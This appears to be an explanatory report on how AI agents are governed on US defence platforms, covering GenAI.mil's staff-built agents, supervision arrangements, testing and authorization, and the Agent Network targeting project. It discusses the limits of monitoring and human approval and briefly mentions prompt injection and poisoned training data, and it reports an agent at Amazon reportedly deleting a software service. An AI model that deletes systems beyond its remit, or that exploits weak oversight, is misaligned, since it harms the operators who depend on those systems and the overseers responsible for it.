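# AI agents on defence platforms: supervision, outside suppliers, testing and retirement

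## What an AI agent does and what a defence platform must govern

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps. It takes in information, works out what to do next, and acts through other software such as a database or a booking system. A chat assistant, by contrast, only answers a question and leaves any action to the person who asked. Armed forces are now adding agents to the shared software platforms where their staff keep data and run applications. The US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, has seven leading AI projects for 2026. One covers agents for office work and another covers agents for battle management.

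Governing an agent on such a platform means deciding who may run it, which systems it may access, what evidence of good behaviour to require before deployment, who supervises it, and how to retire it. Ordinary software raises the same questions, but agents also bring risks of their own. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST listed three in *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*: hostile text in the data an agent reads, models with poisoned training data, and models that take harmful actions with no adversary involved.

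### One late shipment

In an invented, unclassified example, a supply sergeant at an air base is waiting for twelve hydraulic pumps that the mechanics need on Friday. On Tuesday the carrier reports a five-day delay. The sergeant asks a chat assistant for help, and it drafts an email to the carrier and lists depots that might hold spares. The sergeant then phones the depots, compares trucks and places an order. If the assistant invented a depot, the sergeant wastes a phone call.

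With an agent, the sergeant writes one line, "Get twelve pumps to the workshop by Friday noon for under $4,000." The agent might then proceed as follows.

| Step | What happens | What an error does here |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The sergeant states the part, quantity, deadline and cost limit | A vague goal leaves the agent to fill the gaps |
| Plan | The agent lists the work: confirm the delay, find stock elsewhere, compare transport, order, cancel the late shipment | The plan is wrong, but it is still only text |
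| Tool calls that read | The agent queries the carrier's tracking service, the inventory database and the truck timetable | A wrong fact enters the agent's notes |
| Check | The agent compares part number, arrival time and price with the goal | A check against wrong notes passes |
| Approval | The sergeant accepts or rejects the proposed order | A careless yes releases the error |
| Final action | The agent submits the order, cancels the old shipment and notifies the workshop | A truck leaves with the wrong pumps |

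Deleting some text is enough to correct an agent's error until the first tool call that changes someone else's system. After that call, another base has lost twelve pumps from its shelves and the carrier may have sold the old slot.

The mistake usually happens long before the failure. Suppose the inventory database lists two pumps whose part numbers differ only in the last letter, and the agent copies the wrong one. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of six systems that combine several agents. The fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. In the pump example, that evidence might be a crate weight on the truck booking that doesn't match the right pump.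 Nobody has measured how far human readers would agree with the language model's tracing. The runs were also question-answering and programming exercises, which are very different from military logistics.

Sending the order can go wrong even when every fact in it is right. If the ordering system times out after the agent submits the order, the agent cannot tell whether it went through. If the agent tries again, 24 pumps may arrive. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) introduced a test called Limbo for such cases, including requests that complete 90 seconds after the timeout. According to *RetryBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action in 65% of Limbo's late-completion cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 25%. There were no duplicates among 432 repeat requests that reused the original request's key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. In *UndoBench*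 (2026), blind retries duplicated the action in all 400 trials across five workflows without such protection, but never in a workflow where the database refused a second entry. A better model helps, but the dependable remedy is to build this protection into the ordering system, which is the platform owner's responsibility.

### Model, agent, orchestration, deployed system

"The AI" in the pump task refers to several things, and a rule that fits one can miss the others. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three nested levels: the model, the agent and the deployed system. It counts orchestration as part of the agent. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency treats orchestration as a separate layer, which suits a shared platform better because one piece of orchestration software may serve many agents.

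The model is the trained AI system that reads input and produces text or decisions, such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Governing it means choosing the supplier and version, agreeing terms of use and testing what the model can do. A new version may be better on average but read tables of part numbers differently, so the pump agent's behaviour could change even though nobody in the supply office had changed the agent.

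An agent is a model joined to tools, memory and a control loop, so that it can pursue a goal over several steps. The main thing to govern is what the agent has the power to do. With read-only access to the inventory, the pump agent can at worst misinform the sergeant, but with authority to place orders, the same model can use up another base's stock. The usual answer, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give an agent only the data and powers that its present task needs. The pump agent needs to view the stock, place one order under $4,000 and make one cancellation. Memory needs rules too, because an agent that has stored the note "the northern depot is slow" will go on avoiding that depot after it has improved. Richard and colleagues also point out that an agent that retains information is not quite the same agent that testers examined the week before.

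Orchestration is the software that divides a task among agents and tools, passes results between them and decides when a person must approve. Suppose one agent finds pumps in stock, another books the truck and a third updates the workshop's schedule. If the stock agent gives Friday's deadline in local time and the truck agent reads it as Greenwich time, the pumps may arrive late even though each agent did its own job correctly. Wang and colleagues found faults at this level that tests of the model alone would have missed. In one system, where a manager agent assembles a team for each question, a fifth of the 59 failures they traced began with the manager passing on a garbled or substituted task. In another, the model supplier's content filter halted the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs, and in 25 of those the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

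The deployed system consists of the agents, the people who use them and the organisation around them. Agents at two bases may both claim the last twelve pumps, each within its permissions, and testing either agent alone will not settle which base has priority. A sergeant covering two posts may approve orders without reading them. Richard and colleagues argue that fielding agents changes who decides what, who talks to whom and who knows what, often without anyone deciding to make those changes. Somebody has to decide who is responsible for a bad order and how many agents one person can reasonably supervise.

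### How small errors add up

Long tasks are harder than short ones because each extra step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent and nobody corrects errors, then it gets all *N* steps right with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. At 99% a step, a 50-step task succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%. The chance drops below half at 69 steps and to 37% at 100. To finish 50 steps correctly 95% of the time, an agent has to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

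Checking the agent's work after every step makes the task much more likely to succeed. If the check catches and repairs four errors in five, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. If it catches only half the errors, the task succeeds about 78% of the time. These figures assume that the check uses a source other than the agent's own notes. If the agent copied a part number wrongly, comparing the order with that copy will not reveal the mistake.

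Voting is a more elaborate kind of check. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, set a language model the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes just over a million moves with twenty disks. For each move they sampled answers until one led every other by *k* votes. If the right answer has probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right one wins with probability

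1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a million. The system completed the puzzle without an error. But the puzzle's steps are tiny and known in advance, and the method works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the depot has mislabelled its pumps, every vote will go to the wrong pump.

The formula *p*<sup>*N*</sup> also assumes that errors are independent, which is not true of real agents. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated business software. On the longest chains, the pass rate was 74%, compared with the 41% that independent errors would have produced. The 74% excludes tasks that no model solved, and including them lowers it to 61%. Part of the gap arises because the grading checked only the last job and the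 earlier jobs it depended on. Part of it seems genuine, since a model that handles the start of a chain tends to handle the rest.

Wan and colleagues also found that in 77% of the failures on those longest chains, the agent left the business software in the correct state but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. An agent ordering hydraulic pumps could fail this way by placing the right order but giving the sergeant the wrong arrival time. Such an agent also needs to get each order right the first time, and the models differed far more in consistency than in their best performance. Given five attempts at each task, every model passed at least once on 85% to 92% of tasks, but the share passed on all five attempts ranged from 42% to 86%.

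An error can also make later errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which planting wrong answers in a model's history lowered its accuracy on later steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, reports results both above and below those given by the simple formula, so the formula is best treated as a baseline.

How quickly an agent recovers may matter most over a long run. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. Wang and colleagues chose these probabilities for illustration and did not measure them.

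Their 95 real failures show why recovery is hard in practice. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 cases. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restart would have repeated it. Restoring an agent's memory also does not reverse its physical actions, such as sending out a truck. Because the sample contains only failures, we cannot use it to estimate how often agents recover and go on to succeed.

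### Where the person stands

Human supervision here means a person's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what an agent does in time to affect the outcome. The Digital Transformation Agency calls the three common arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop, terms that also appear in military writing.

When a person is in the loop, they approve each sensitive action before it happens. The sergeant sees the order and clicks yes or no. This gives the most control but takes the most time. If each late shipment needs three approvals (the order, the cancellation and the notice to the workshop), a depot with 200 late shipments a day produces 600 requests, or ten hours' work at a minute each.

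When a person is on the loop, the agent acts without waiting for approval, but the person watches and can pause or override it. The sergeant watches the orders go out on a screen and can stop a bad one. This works if there is time between the order and its consequence, for instance because the warehouse loads trucks only at six in the evening. It doesn't work for a message to another unit, which can't be stopped once the agent sends it.

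A person who is out of the loop sets the goal and the limits, then reviews the results later through audits or samples. The sergeant might find out on Monday what the agent bought on Friday. The cost limit and the agent's permissions replace the sergeant's judgement as the check on what the agent buys.

The same agent can run under all three, reading stock records freely, booking trucks while someone watches and asking before it cancels anything. The label doesn't determine how good the supervision is. Richard and colleagues warn that approval becomes routine as a system gets more reliable, and that when staff approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decision. They want commanders to measure how often operators reject recommendations and to record why.

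### From proposal to retirement

An agent's life on a platform has seven stages, here for the pump agent.

1. Proposal. The supply office asks for an agent to rebook late shipments, and names an owner, the data the agent needs and the actions it may take.
2. Evaluation. Testers run it on past delays and on planted faults, such as a near-identical part number or a timeout. They read its trajectory, the whole sequence of steps and tool calls, as well as its final answer.
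3. Authorization. A senior official decides whether to accept the security risk of running it on the network.
4. Use. Sergeants give it real shipments, perhaps at one base first and with approval of every order.
5. Monitoring. Someone compares what it orders with what the workshops needed.
6. Change. A new model version, a new tool or another depot's database sends it back for at least some of its tests.
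7. Retirement. The owner withdraws its access, decides what happens to its stored data and finds another way to do the work that had come to depend on it.

In practice the stages overlap. Richard and colleagues observe that military testers usually treat their evidence as valid until somebody declares a change to the system. But the behaviour of an agent with a memory can drift without any declared change, so monitoring sometimes has to trigger a new evaluation. The assurance case, which is the claim that the agent is acceptable and the evidence and argument supporting it, therefore needs to state the conditions under which it expires.

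NIST's glossary entry *Authorization* defines a US government authorization to operate as a senior official's decision to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. The decision therefore concerns things like who can log in and where the data goes, so the pump agent could be authorized and still order the wrong pumps.

Many people in the field dislike the process. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, relays complaints that it is slow and duplicative and calls federal security compliance a major barrier between commercial technology and the troops. In 2025 the Pentagon announced a replacement for its Risk Management Framework. MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reported that the replacement has five phases (design, build,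 test, onboard and operate). The Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* places authorization in the onboarding phase and monitoring in the operations phase. Shery Thomas, a Navy IT officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* that staff had often treated authorization as an endpoint and now need to treat security as a continuing state. That approach suits AI agents well, at least in principle.

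An authorization applies to a system in a particular setting, described by its cloud Impact Level and its network. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, Level 4 for controlled unclassified information such as personnel or logistics records, Level 5 for more sensitive unclassified material, and Level 6 for information classified up to Secret. The scale does not cover Top Secret work. Among the networks, NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, SIPRNet carries Secret and JWICS carries Top Secret. The pump agent would probably run on NIPRNet at Level 4 or 5, and moving it to SIPRNet would normally require a new authorization decision.

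### The strategy of January 2026

In a memorandum of 9 January signed by its head, Pete Hegseth, the Department of War (2026) told the American forces to become "AI-first" and named seven "pace-setting projects". Three concern warfighting. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting, Agent Network develops agents for battle management and decision support, and Ender's Foundry speeds up simulation. Two concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours, and Project Grant is meant to make deterrence more dynamic, though the memorandum is vague about how. The other two serve the whole organisation. GenAI.mil gives three million staff access to commercial models, starting at Impact Level 5 according to the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*,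 and Enterprise Agents is to set out how to build and deploy office agents. Each project has a single leader, reports monthly and had six months to give a first demonstration. A companion memorandum, summarised in the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, sets up a common data platform for agents and other applications.

The strategy affects nearly every stage of the pump agent's life cycle. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to repeat an evaluation each time the model changes. He lists authorizations to operate and testing among the "blockers" to eliminate, and gives a monthly Barrier Removal Board the power to waive requirements not set by statute. He openly accepts this trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment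 is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend. Program managers must buy systems with open interfaces, so that outside companies can connect their products without the main contractor's help. Measures of usage and mission impact are to be the main basis for deciding what to fund and what to drop. Whether that is a sensible way to retire an agent depends on how the Pentagon's AI office defines impact, since sergeants may use an agent every day even if it orders the wrong pumps.

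## Agents built by staff: GenAI.mil and Agent Designer

Since March 2026, users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal website for commercial AI models, have been able to build agents there without writing code. Within five weeks they had built more than 100,000. The person who wants an agent can design it, try it out and start using it the same morning, whereas in the seven stages of the pump agent's life, an office proposes one agent and other people test, authorize and watch it.

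### From one model to three

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) said in its launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), that every tool on the site is cleared for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5 and that training is free. In an email quoted in Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Hegseth told all staff to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

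About 80,000 Pentagon staff used generative AI before GenAI.mil launched, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). GenAI.mil had 1.1 million users by February, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026), and 1.6 million by late June, according to CDAO (2026).

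These totals seem to count anyone who has ever used the site, but some sources treat them as counts of daily users. Michael described his 1.5 million as using AI "every day", and Defense One's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a Google-sponsored page, called a later total of 1.7 million "daily users". James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, was more careful in September. He said that of the 1.7 million people who had used the site, about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure from another senior official. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, since Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, had already given 1.7 million in early July.

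Agent Designer, the tool for building agents, arrived on 10 March 2026 as a feature of Gemini. Kelly (2026) announced it for Google in *Gemini for Government*, which limited it to unclassified work. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined GenAI.mil on 31 August, more than six months after the Pentagon had announced ChatGPT. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both are cleared for Impact Level 5. A contract dispute kept Anthropic's Claude off the site. ChatGPT lets users make "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot with a user's own instructions and files, and Grok has "reusable playbooks". Staff can therefore build reusable assistants in three places, and any inventory would have to cover all of them.

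### What a user can build

Staff make an agent mostly by filling in a form. A how-to guide by jeranaias (2026) lists three fields: a name, a description of up to 128 characters, and instructions in plain English. Staff also pick a version of Gemini and can upload reference documents.

Some of the most popular agents draft routine staff papers, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). These include after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates of what an operation will need. A person is supposed to review each draft before submitting it. Other agents describe images or analyse financial data. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, described a weightier use to a House subcommittee in May, saying that agents were giving staff real-time guidance on the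 law of armed conflict and "replacing static manuals" (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*).

The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* promised agents that perform multi-step tasks, take in "various data sources" and go to whole teams "for immediate deployment". Silas Schaeffer, a training specialist on contract to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, tried the tool in the spring and found that it did less. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, he described an agent he had built to write a brief on personnel recovery news every morning. It wrote the brief but could not email it to his team, or even to him. Agents could read public sources and uploaded files but could not access email or SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The platform retained nothing between sessions and could not produce a spreadsheet file.

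If an agent is something that acts through other software, much of what staff have built is closer to a chat assistant with saved instructions. Staff couldn't build the pump agent this way. A sergeant could upload Tuesday's stock list and get a draft order, but the agent couldn't query the live inventory or place the order. This limit probably protects the Pentagon more than any review of agents would, because an error remains text until a person acts on it. *Breaking Defense* lists several accidents with agents elsewhere, including one at Amazon in which an agent reportedly deleted a software service and caused a 13-hour outage. Unlike that agent, Schaeffer's had no power to delete things.

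Staff have ways around the limit, though. The sample agent in the guide by jeranaias helps them write small programs for SharePoint and Microsoft's automation tools. It can't access those systems, but a user can paste its code into them. Schaeffer also mentions a new programming interface that connects GenAI.mil to developers' own tools, although the connection often failed. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI*, Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said that Marines were making agents that collect information from their own inboxes, and that such an agent can access whatever its owner can. Clark did not say which software they were using, so his account doesn't contradict Schaeffer's, but it does mean that staff-built agents with much wider access already exist on military networks.

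Sharing an agent carries a risk even when the agent only reads files. CDAO identifies the Google product on GenAI.mil as Gemini Enterprise. In the commercial version, according to Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent*, anyone who receives a shared agent can question it about its uploaded files, even without permission to open them. If a clerk uploaded a roster that included home addresses and shared the agent with forty colleagues, all forty could ask for the addresses. The Pentagon has not published its own settings, but they differ from Google's in at least one respect. The commercial product offers a link for sharing an agent, while Schaeffer found none and had to add colleagues one at a time.

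### How many agents, and how many in use

Stanley expected users to build a handful of agents, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, another Google-sponsored page. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, gave another early count in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, but the public figures do not form a steady series.

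| Date (2026) | Agents | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week after launch | Over 40,000 | "created" | Defense One, sponsored by Google |
| Mid-April | Over 103,000 | "built" | Unnamed official in Breaking Defense |
| 23 April | 100,000 | "built" | Glassman in DefenseScoop |
| 14 May | Over 60,000 | "deployed", through an "Agent Factory" | Stanley |
| 23 June | "Hundreds of thousands" | "deploying" | CDAO |
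| 6 July | More than 100,000 | "custom AI agents" | Edwards |
| About November | More than 500,000 | "deployed" | Defense One, sponsored by Google |

The drop in May is the oddest entry. Stanley may have counted only agents that their builders had put into service, or only those from one part of the platform, since no other source in the table mentions an Agent Factory. His staff may also have used a number from late March. The July figure looks like April's repeated, and it is compatible with "hundreds of thousands" only because "more than" has no upper limit. The half million is plausible, although Google has an interest in a large number. Staff built about 20,000 agents a week at first, and at that pace they would have reached 700,000 by early November.

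None of these figures gives the number of agents in regular use. The best evidence is the session count that the official gave to *Breaking Defense*. A session is one use of one agent by one person. By mid-April the platform had recorded more than 1.1 million sessions, or about eleven for each agent built. The official put the current rate at about 180,000 a week, which is fewer than two per agent and below the average of at least 220,000 a week over the first five weeks. So weekly use had apparently fallen from an early peak while the number of agents kept rising.

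Use is also very uneven. *Breaking Defense* explains that a popular agent may account for thousands of sessions a week and a niche one for a single session ever. If thirty popular agents drew 3,000 sessions each, they would account for half the weekly total, and the remaining 103,000 or so agents would average less than one session each. Even if every session in a week belonged to a different person, no more than 15% of the platform's 1.2 million users at the time could have run an agent that week. The Pentagon has published no later session count, so outsiders can't tell whether the half million agents counted in November get more use than the 100,000 counted in April.

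### Users and training

Far fewer people have been trained than have used the platform. In May, Stanley reported over 1.2 million users and more than 30,000 people trained, or about one user in forty. A month later, Michael reported 1.5 million users and said that 50,000 people had signed up for training, with a waiting list. That is one user in thirty, though some of those who signed up had presumably not yet taken the course. Neither man said whether his training figure included people who watch the free on-demand lessons, or how many of the courses cover building agents.

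Staff seem to want more of it. An August workshop at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma drew an overflow crowd, as did two smaller sessions on subjects including agents, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*.

Michael was not worried about the gap. He said that written policies and "guardrails" were in place, and compared GenAI.mil with a web browser, which staff can also misuse and the Pentagon also governs by policy. The comparison is fair for someone who asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer, but weaker for shared agents, because the builder's mistake affects colleagues who may never have seen the agent's instructions.

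### Who keeps track

A platform owner would need some basic controls to manage several hundred thousand agents, and Google sells several of these controls. Google Cloud's *Agents overview* describes a setting that requires an administrator to approve each request to share an agent. Google Cloud also advertises a "single control plane" with auditing to prevent what it calls AI sprawl. It is mostly unknown whether the Pentagon has switched these on.

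| Control | Google's commercial product | What is public about GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sharing | Optional, and off by default | Nothing |
| Central inventory | One management system for all agents | Total counts, but no list and no account of who keeps one |
| Named owner | Yes, and an administrator can transfer ownership | Nothing |
| Logs | Auditing tools | Session counts, so some logging exists; nothing on what the logs hold or who reads them |
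| Expiry of unused agents | No sign of it in the sharing and management guides | Nothing |

The lack of public rules on ownership and expiry matters because service members change posts every few years. Suppose a clerk uploads the travel rules to an agent in March and shares it with thirty colleagues. The rules change in July, and the clerk moves to another base in August. The agent will keep giving the March rates until somebody notices, and the colleagues may not know whom to tell. An administrator who could see the agent's owner and its last update could fix this quickly.

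The closest thing to a public inventory is a Marine Corps plan to build a registry of agents. Clark said that hackathon participants would help build it and that the service hoped to start using it by the end of 2026 to "track and understand who has what and who's using it". He also hoped it would reduce the number of agents. The plan covers only one service, and the need for it suggests that the Marine Corps does not have this information now.

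Officials answer questions about safety by pointing to the authorization to operate. The official who spoke to *Breaking Defense* said that authorization at Impact Level 5 showed that the agents met "rigorous security controls". Security staff can hardly have examined each agent. Stanley said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* that an authorization can take as long as two years, and staff built 103,000 agents in five weeks. The authorization must therefore cover the tool that makes the agents, not the instructions each user writes. Robert Malpass, a deputy in Stanley's office, credited its test team with working "tirelessly" on how to evaluate workflows that use AI, but he gave no results.

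Few people seem to have the job of checking these agents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Meanwhile the Pentagon was adding people to spread the technology. In May it set up a GenAI.mil Task Force under two captains as a 180-day pilot (Collins, 2026, *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption*). The task force places technical experts inside operational units and has put agents into the daily work of the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg. Its mission is adoption (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Its experts might well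 spot a bad agent while working with users, but nothing published makes that part of their job.

### Letting staff build freely

Officials who favour open access first cite the need for speed. Andrew Mapes, another senior member of Stanley's office, told an intelligence conference in the spring that the military could no longer take five to ten years to bring in something new. A central team that built agents on request would soon have a backlog, and by the time it delivered an agent, the underlying model would be out of date.

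Local knowledge is another reason. The person who writes a weekly report knows its format, readers and usual mistakes, while a programmer in Washington does not. Malpass made a similar point when he said that anybody in the Pentagon can now fit advanced AI to "their own context". The person who writes the report is also well placed to notice when the agent gets it wrong, at least as long as nobody else uses the agent.

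The department is also short of people. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Glassman said that the department had lost "some really, really good people" in the cuts and that the war with Iran had created more work for those who remained. He told one short-handed team to use GenAI.mil for a report it had to deliver to Congress, and to do its best. A week later, he said, the team called it the best report it had written in five years.

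This evidence is thin because the team graded its own work and Glassman did not identify the report. Michael also named no specific case when he gave the example of a report to Congress that takes five hours of staff time instead of 200. Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the change to the move from typewriters to Microsoft Word. He may be right that the benefit is real and hard to measure. But the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had not evaluated the effects of its job cuts, so nobody knows how much work the agents need to replace or how much they have replaced.

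The objection to letting staff build agents is that nobody can follow what all of them do. In Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, an unnamed intelligence security official welcomed the chance for people to build their own agents but acknowledged that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. The article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. It paraphrases a single official, who was talking about agents across the Pentagon, not only those on GenAI.mil.

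The 1.1 million sessions took place over about five weeks, or about 31,000 a day. If reviewers read 1% of them and spent two minutes on each, they would need about 10.5 hours a day, or about 8.6 hours at the lower rate of 180,000 sessions a week. Two full-time reviewers could manage that, which is a trivial amount of work for an organisation with three million staff.

But such a sample would cover only about 11,000 sessions over the five weeks. Even if each came from a different agent, the reviewers would miss more than 90,000 of the 103,000 agents. An agent with the average eleven sessions would have about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the sample. Two minutes is also too short to check a draft against the regulation it cites, and allowing ten minutes a session would raise the daily workload to 52 hours. The official is therefore probably right about tracking every agent's performance.

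The Pentagon could govern the agents more easily if it didn't treat them all alike. Reading the instructions of half a million agents once, at five minutes each, would take about 21 people a full year, and most of that effort would go on agents that hardly anyone uses. It would make more sense to switch off any agent that has been idle for, say, ninety days. Reviewers could then read only the agents that builders want to share outside their own office or that answer questions on subjects like the law of armed conflict, and skip those that do routine work such as formatting one captain's weekly report.

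A shortage of computing power may force the Pentagon to reduce its number of agents anyway. Stanley said in September that his office was considering how to change its approach to integrating agents. He said the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", and that he wanted models of the right size for each use. Mazol said at the same conference that commercial models would also go onto the Secret and Top Secret networks and into special access programs, where far fewer people have the clearance to check an agent's work.

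## Agents that prepare targeting options: Agent Network

Most agents on GenAI.mil write drafts that a person then edits. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of agents that prepare options for commanders, including options about what to strike. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The department also says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

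The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the regional military commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. Central Command, which fought the 2026 war with Iran, is not among them. The release names two suppliers, Palantir, the data-analysis company behind the Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a startup that makes orchestration software. It also credits "frontier AI companies" without naming any, so outsiders don't know whose models the agents run on.

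It is unclear how much of Agent Network existed in June. The Pentagon described the agents in the present tense and called the project "launched", but it also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding, so development was evidently unfinished. The announcement came two weeks before the January strategy's deadline for a first demonstration, but it did not describe one. Since then, officials have published no test results, contract value or date when any of the three commands started using the agents.

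European Command may be the furthest along. In May Stanley told Congress that his office and the command were developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative together. They had already turned Maven into a command-and-control system that replaces the command's older shared picture of the battlefield.

### Maven and Lumbra

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 with the narrow aim of using image-recognition models to alert intelligence analysts when something of interest appeared in drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching the video for small anomalies. The models worked, by Stanley's account, but the analysts still had to move between eight disconnected screens and a stack of PowerPoint slides. The Maven team therefore sent engineers to sit with military units and build software around how the units made decisions.

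The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that work, combines intelligence and other data in one display and speeds up target selection. A five-year contract extended it to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Mazol, the deputy under secretary, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record (a formal acquisition program) by the end of the fiscal year.

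Maven has also spread beyond targeting. Edwards reported in September that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Replacing them is convenient for users, but it leaves officers fewer places to check Maven's information. If agents and staff both rely on Maven, a wrong location in it will look right to both.

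Maven gives a person a better display to search. As far as the announcement shows, Agent Network's agents would search continuously without a person asking, and would write up what they found as an option for the commander.

Lumbra probably provides the orchestration. Aaron Brown, a former CIA officer, and Michael Hiebert, a former special forces infantry officer, founded the company in 2025. *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that an unnamed intelligence agency gave Lumbra a multimillion-dollar contract two months after it launched its platform, and that its agents were running on a top-secret network within six months. The platform works with models from different suppliers, which is useful to the department because it fell out with Anthropic while Maven was using Claude.

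The platform has three parts. Nebula runs the agents and traces each claim they make to the original source, so an expert can check it. StarChart links facts from different datasets and labels them by sensitivity. Astrolabe tests agents before deployment, enforces rules on them and monitors them afterwards for worrying behaviour. These are the company's descriptions, and nobody has published an independent test. Lumbra's *Nebula*, a sales page on Amazon's cloud marketplace, also promises "human oversight on every agent action". That can't be literally true of agents that scan continuously, because one agent making one query a second makes 86,400 a day. The promise presumably means that the software logs every action and a person can look at the log.

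Public money for Palantir keeps growing, although officials have not tied any of the published sums to Agent Network. *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Feinberg ordered up to $243.9 million for unspecified Palantir services through March 2027, in a memo that mentioned delays in munitions production. The Pentagon has also asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion in fiscal 2027 to widen access to Maven.

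### The Pentagon's account of the war with Iran

The main public evidence that Maven works comes from the people who run it. In his May testimony, Stanley said that Maven and the Pentagon's common data platform had "enabled" American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran within weeks. In September he put the period at 38 days, which works out to about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes.

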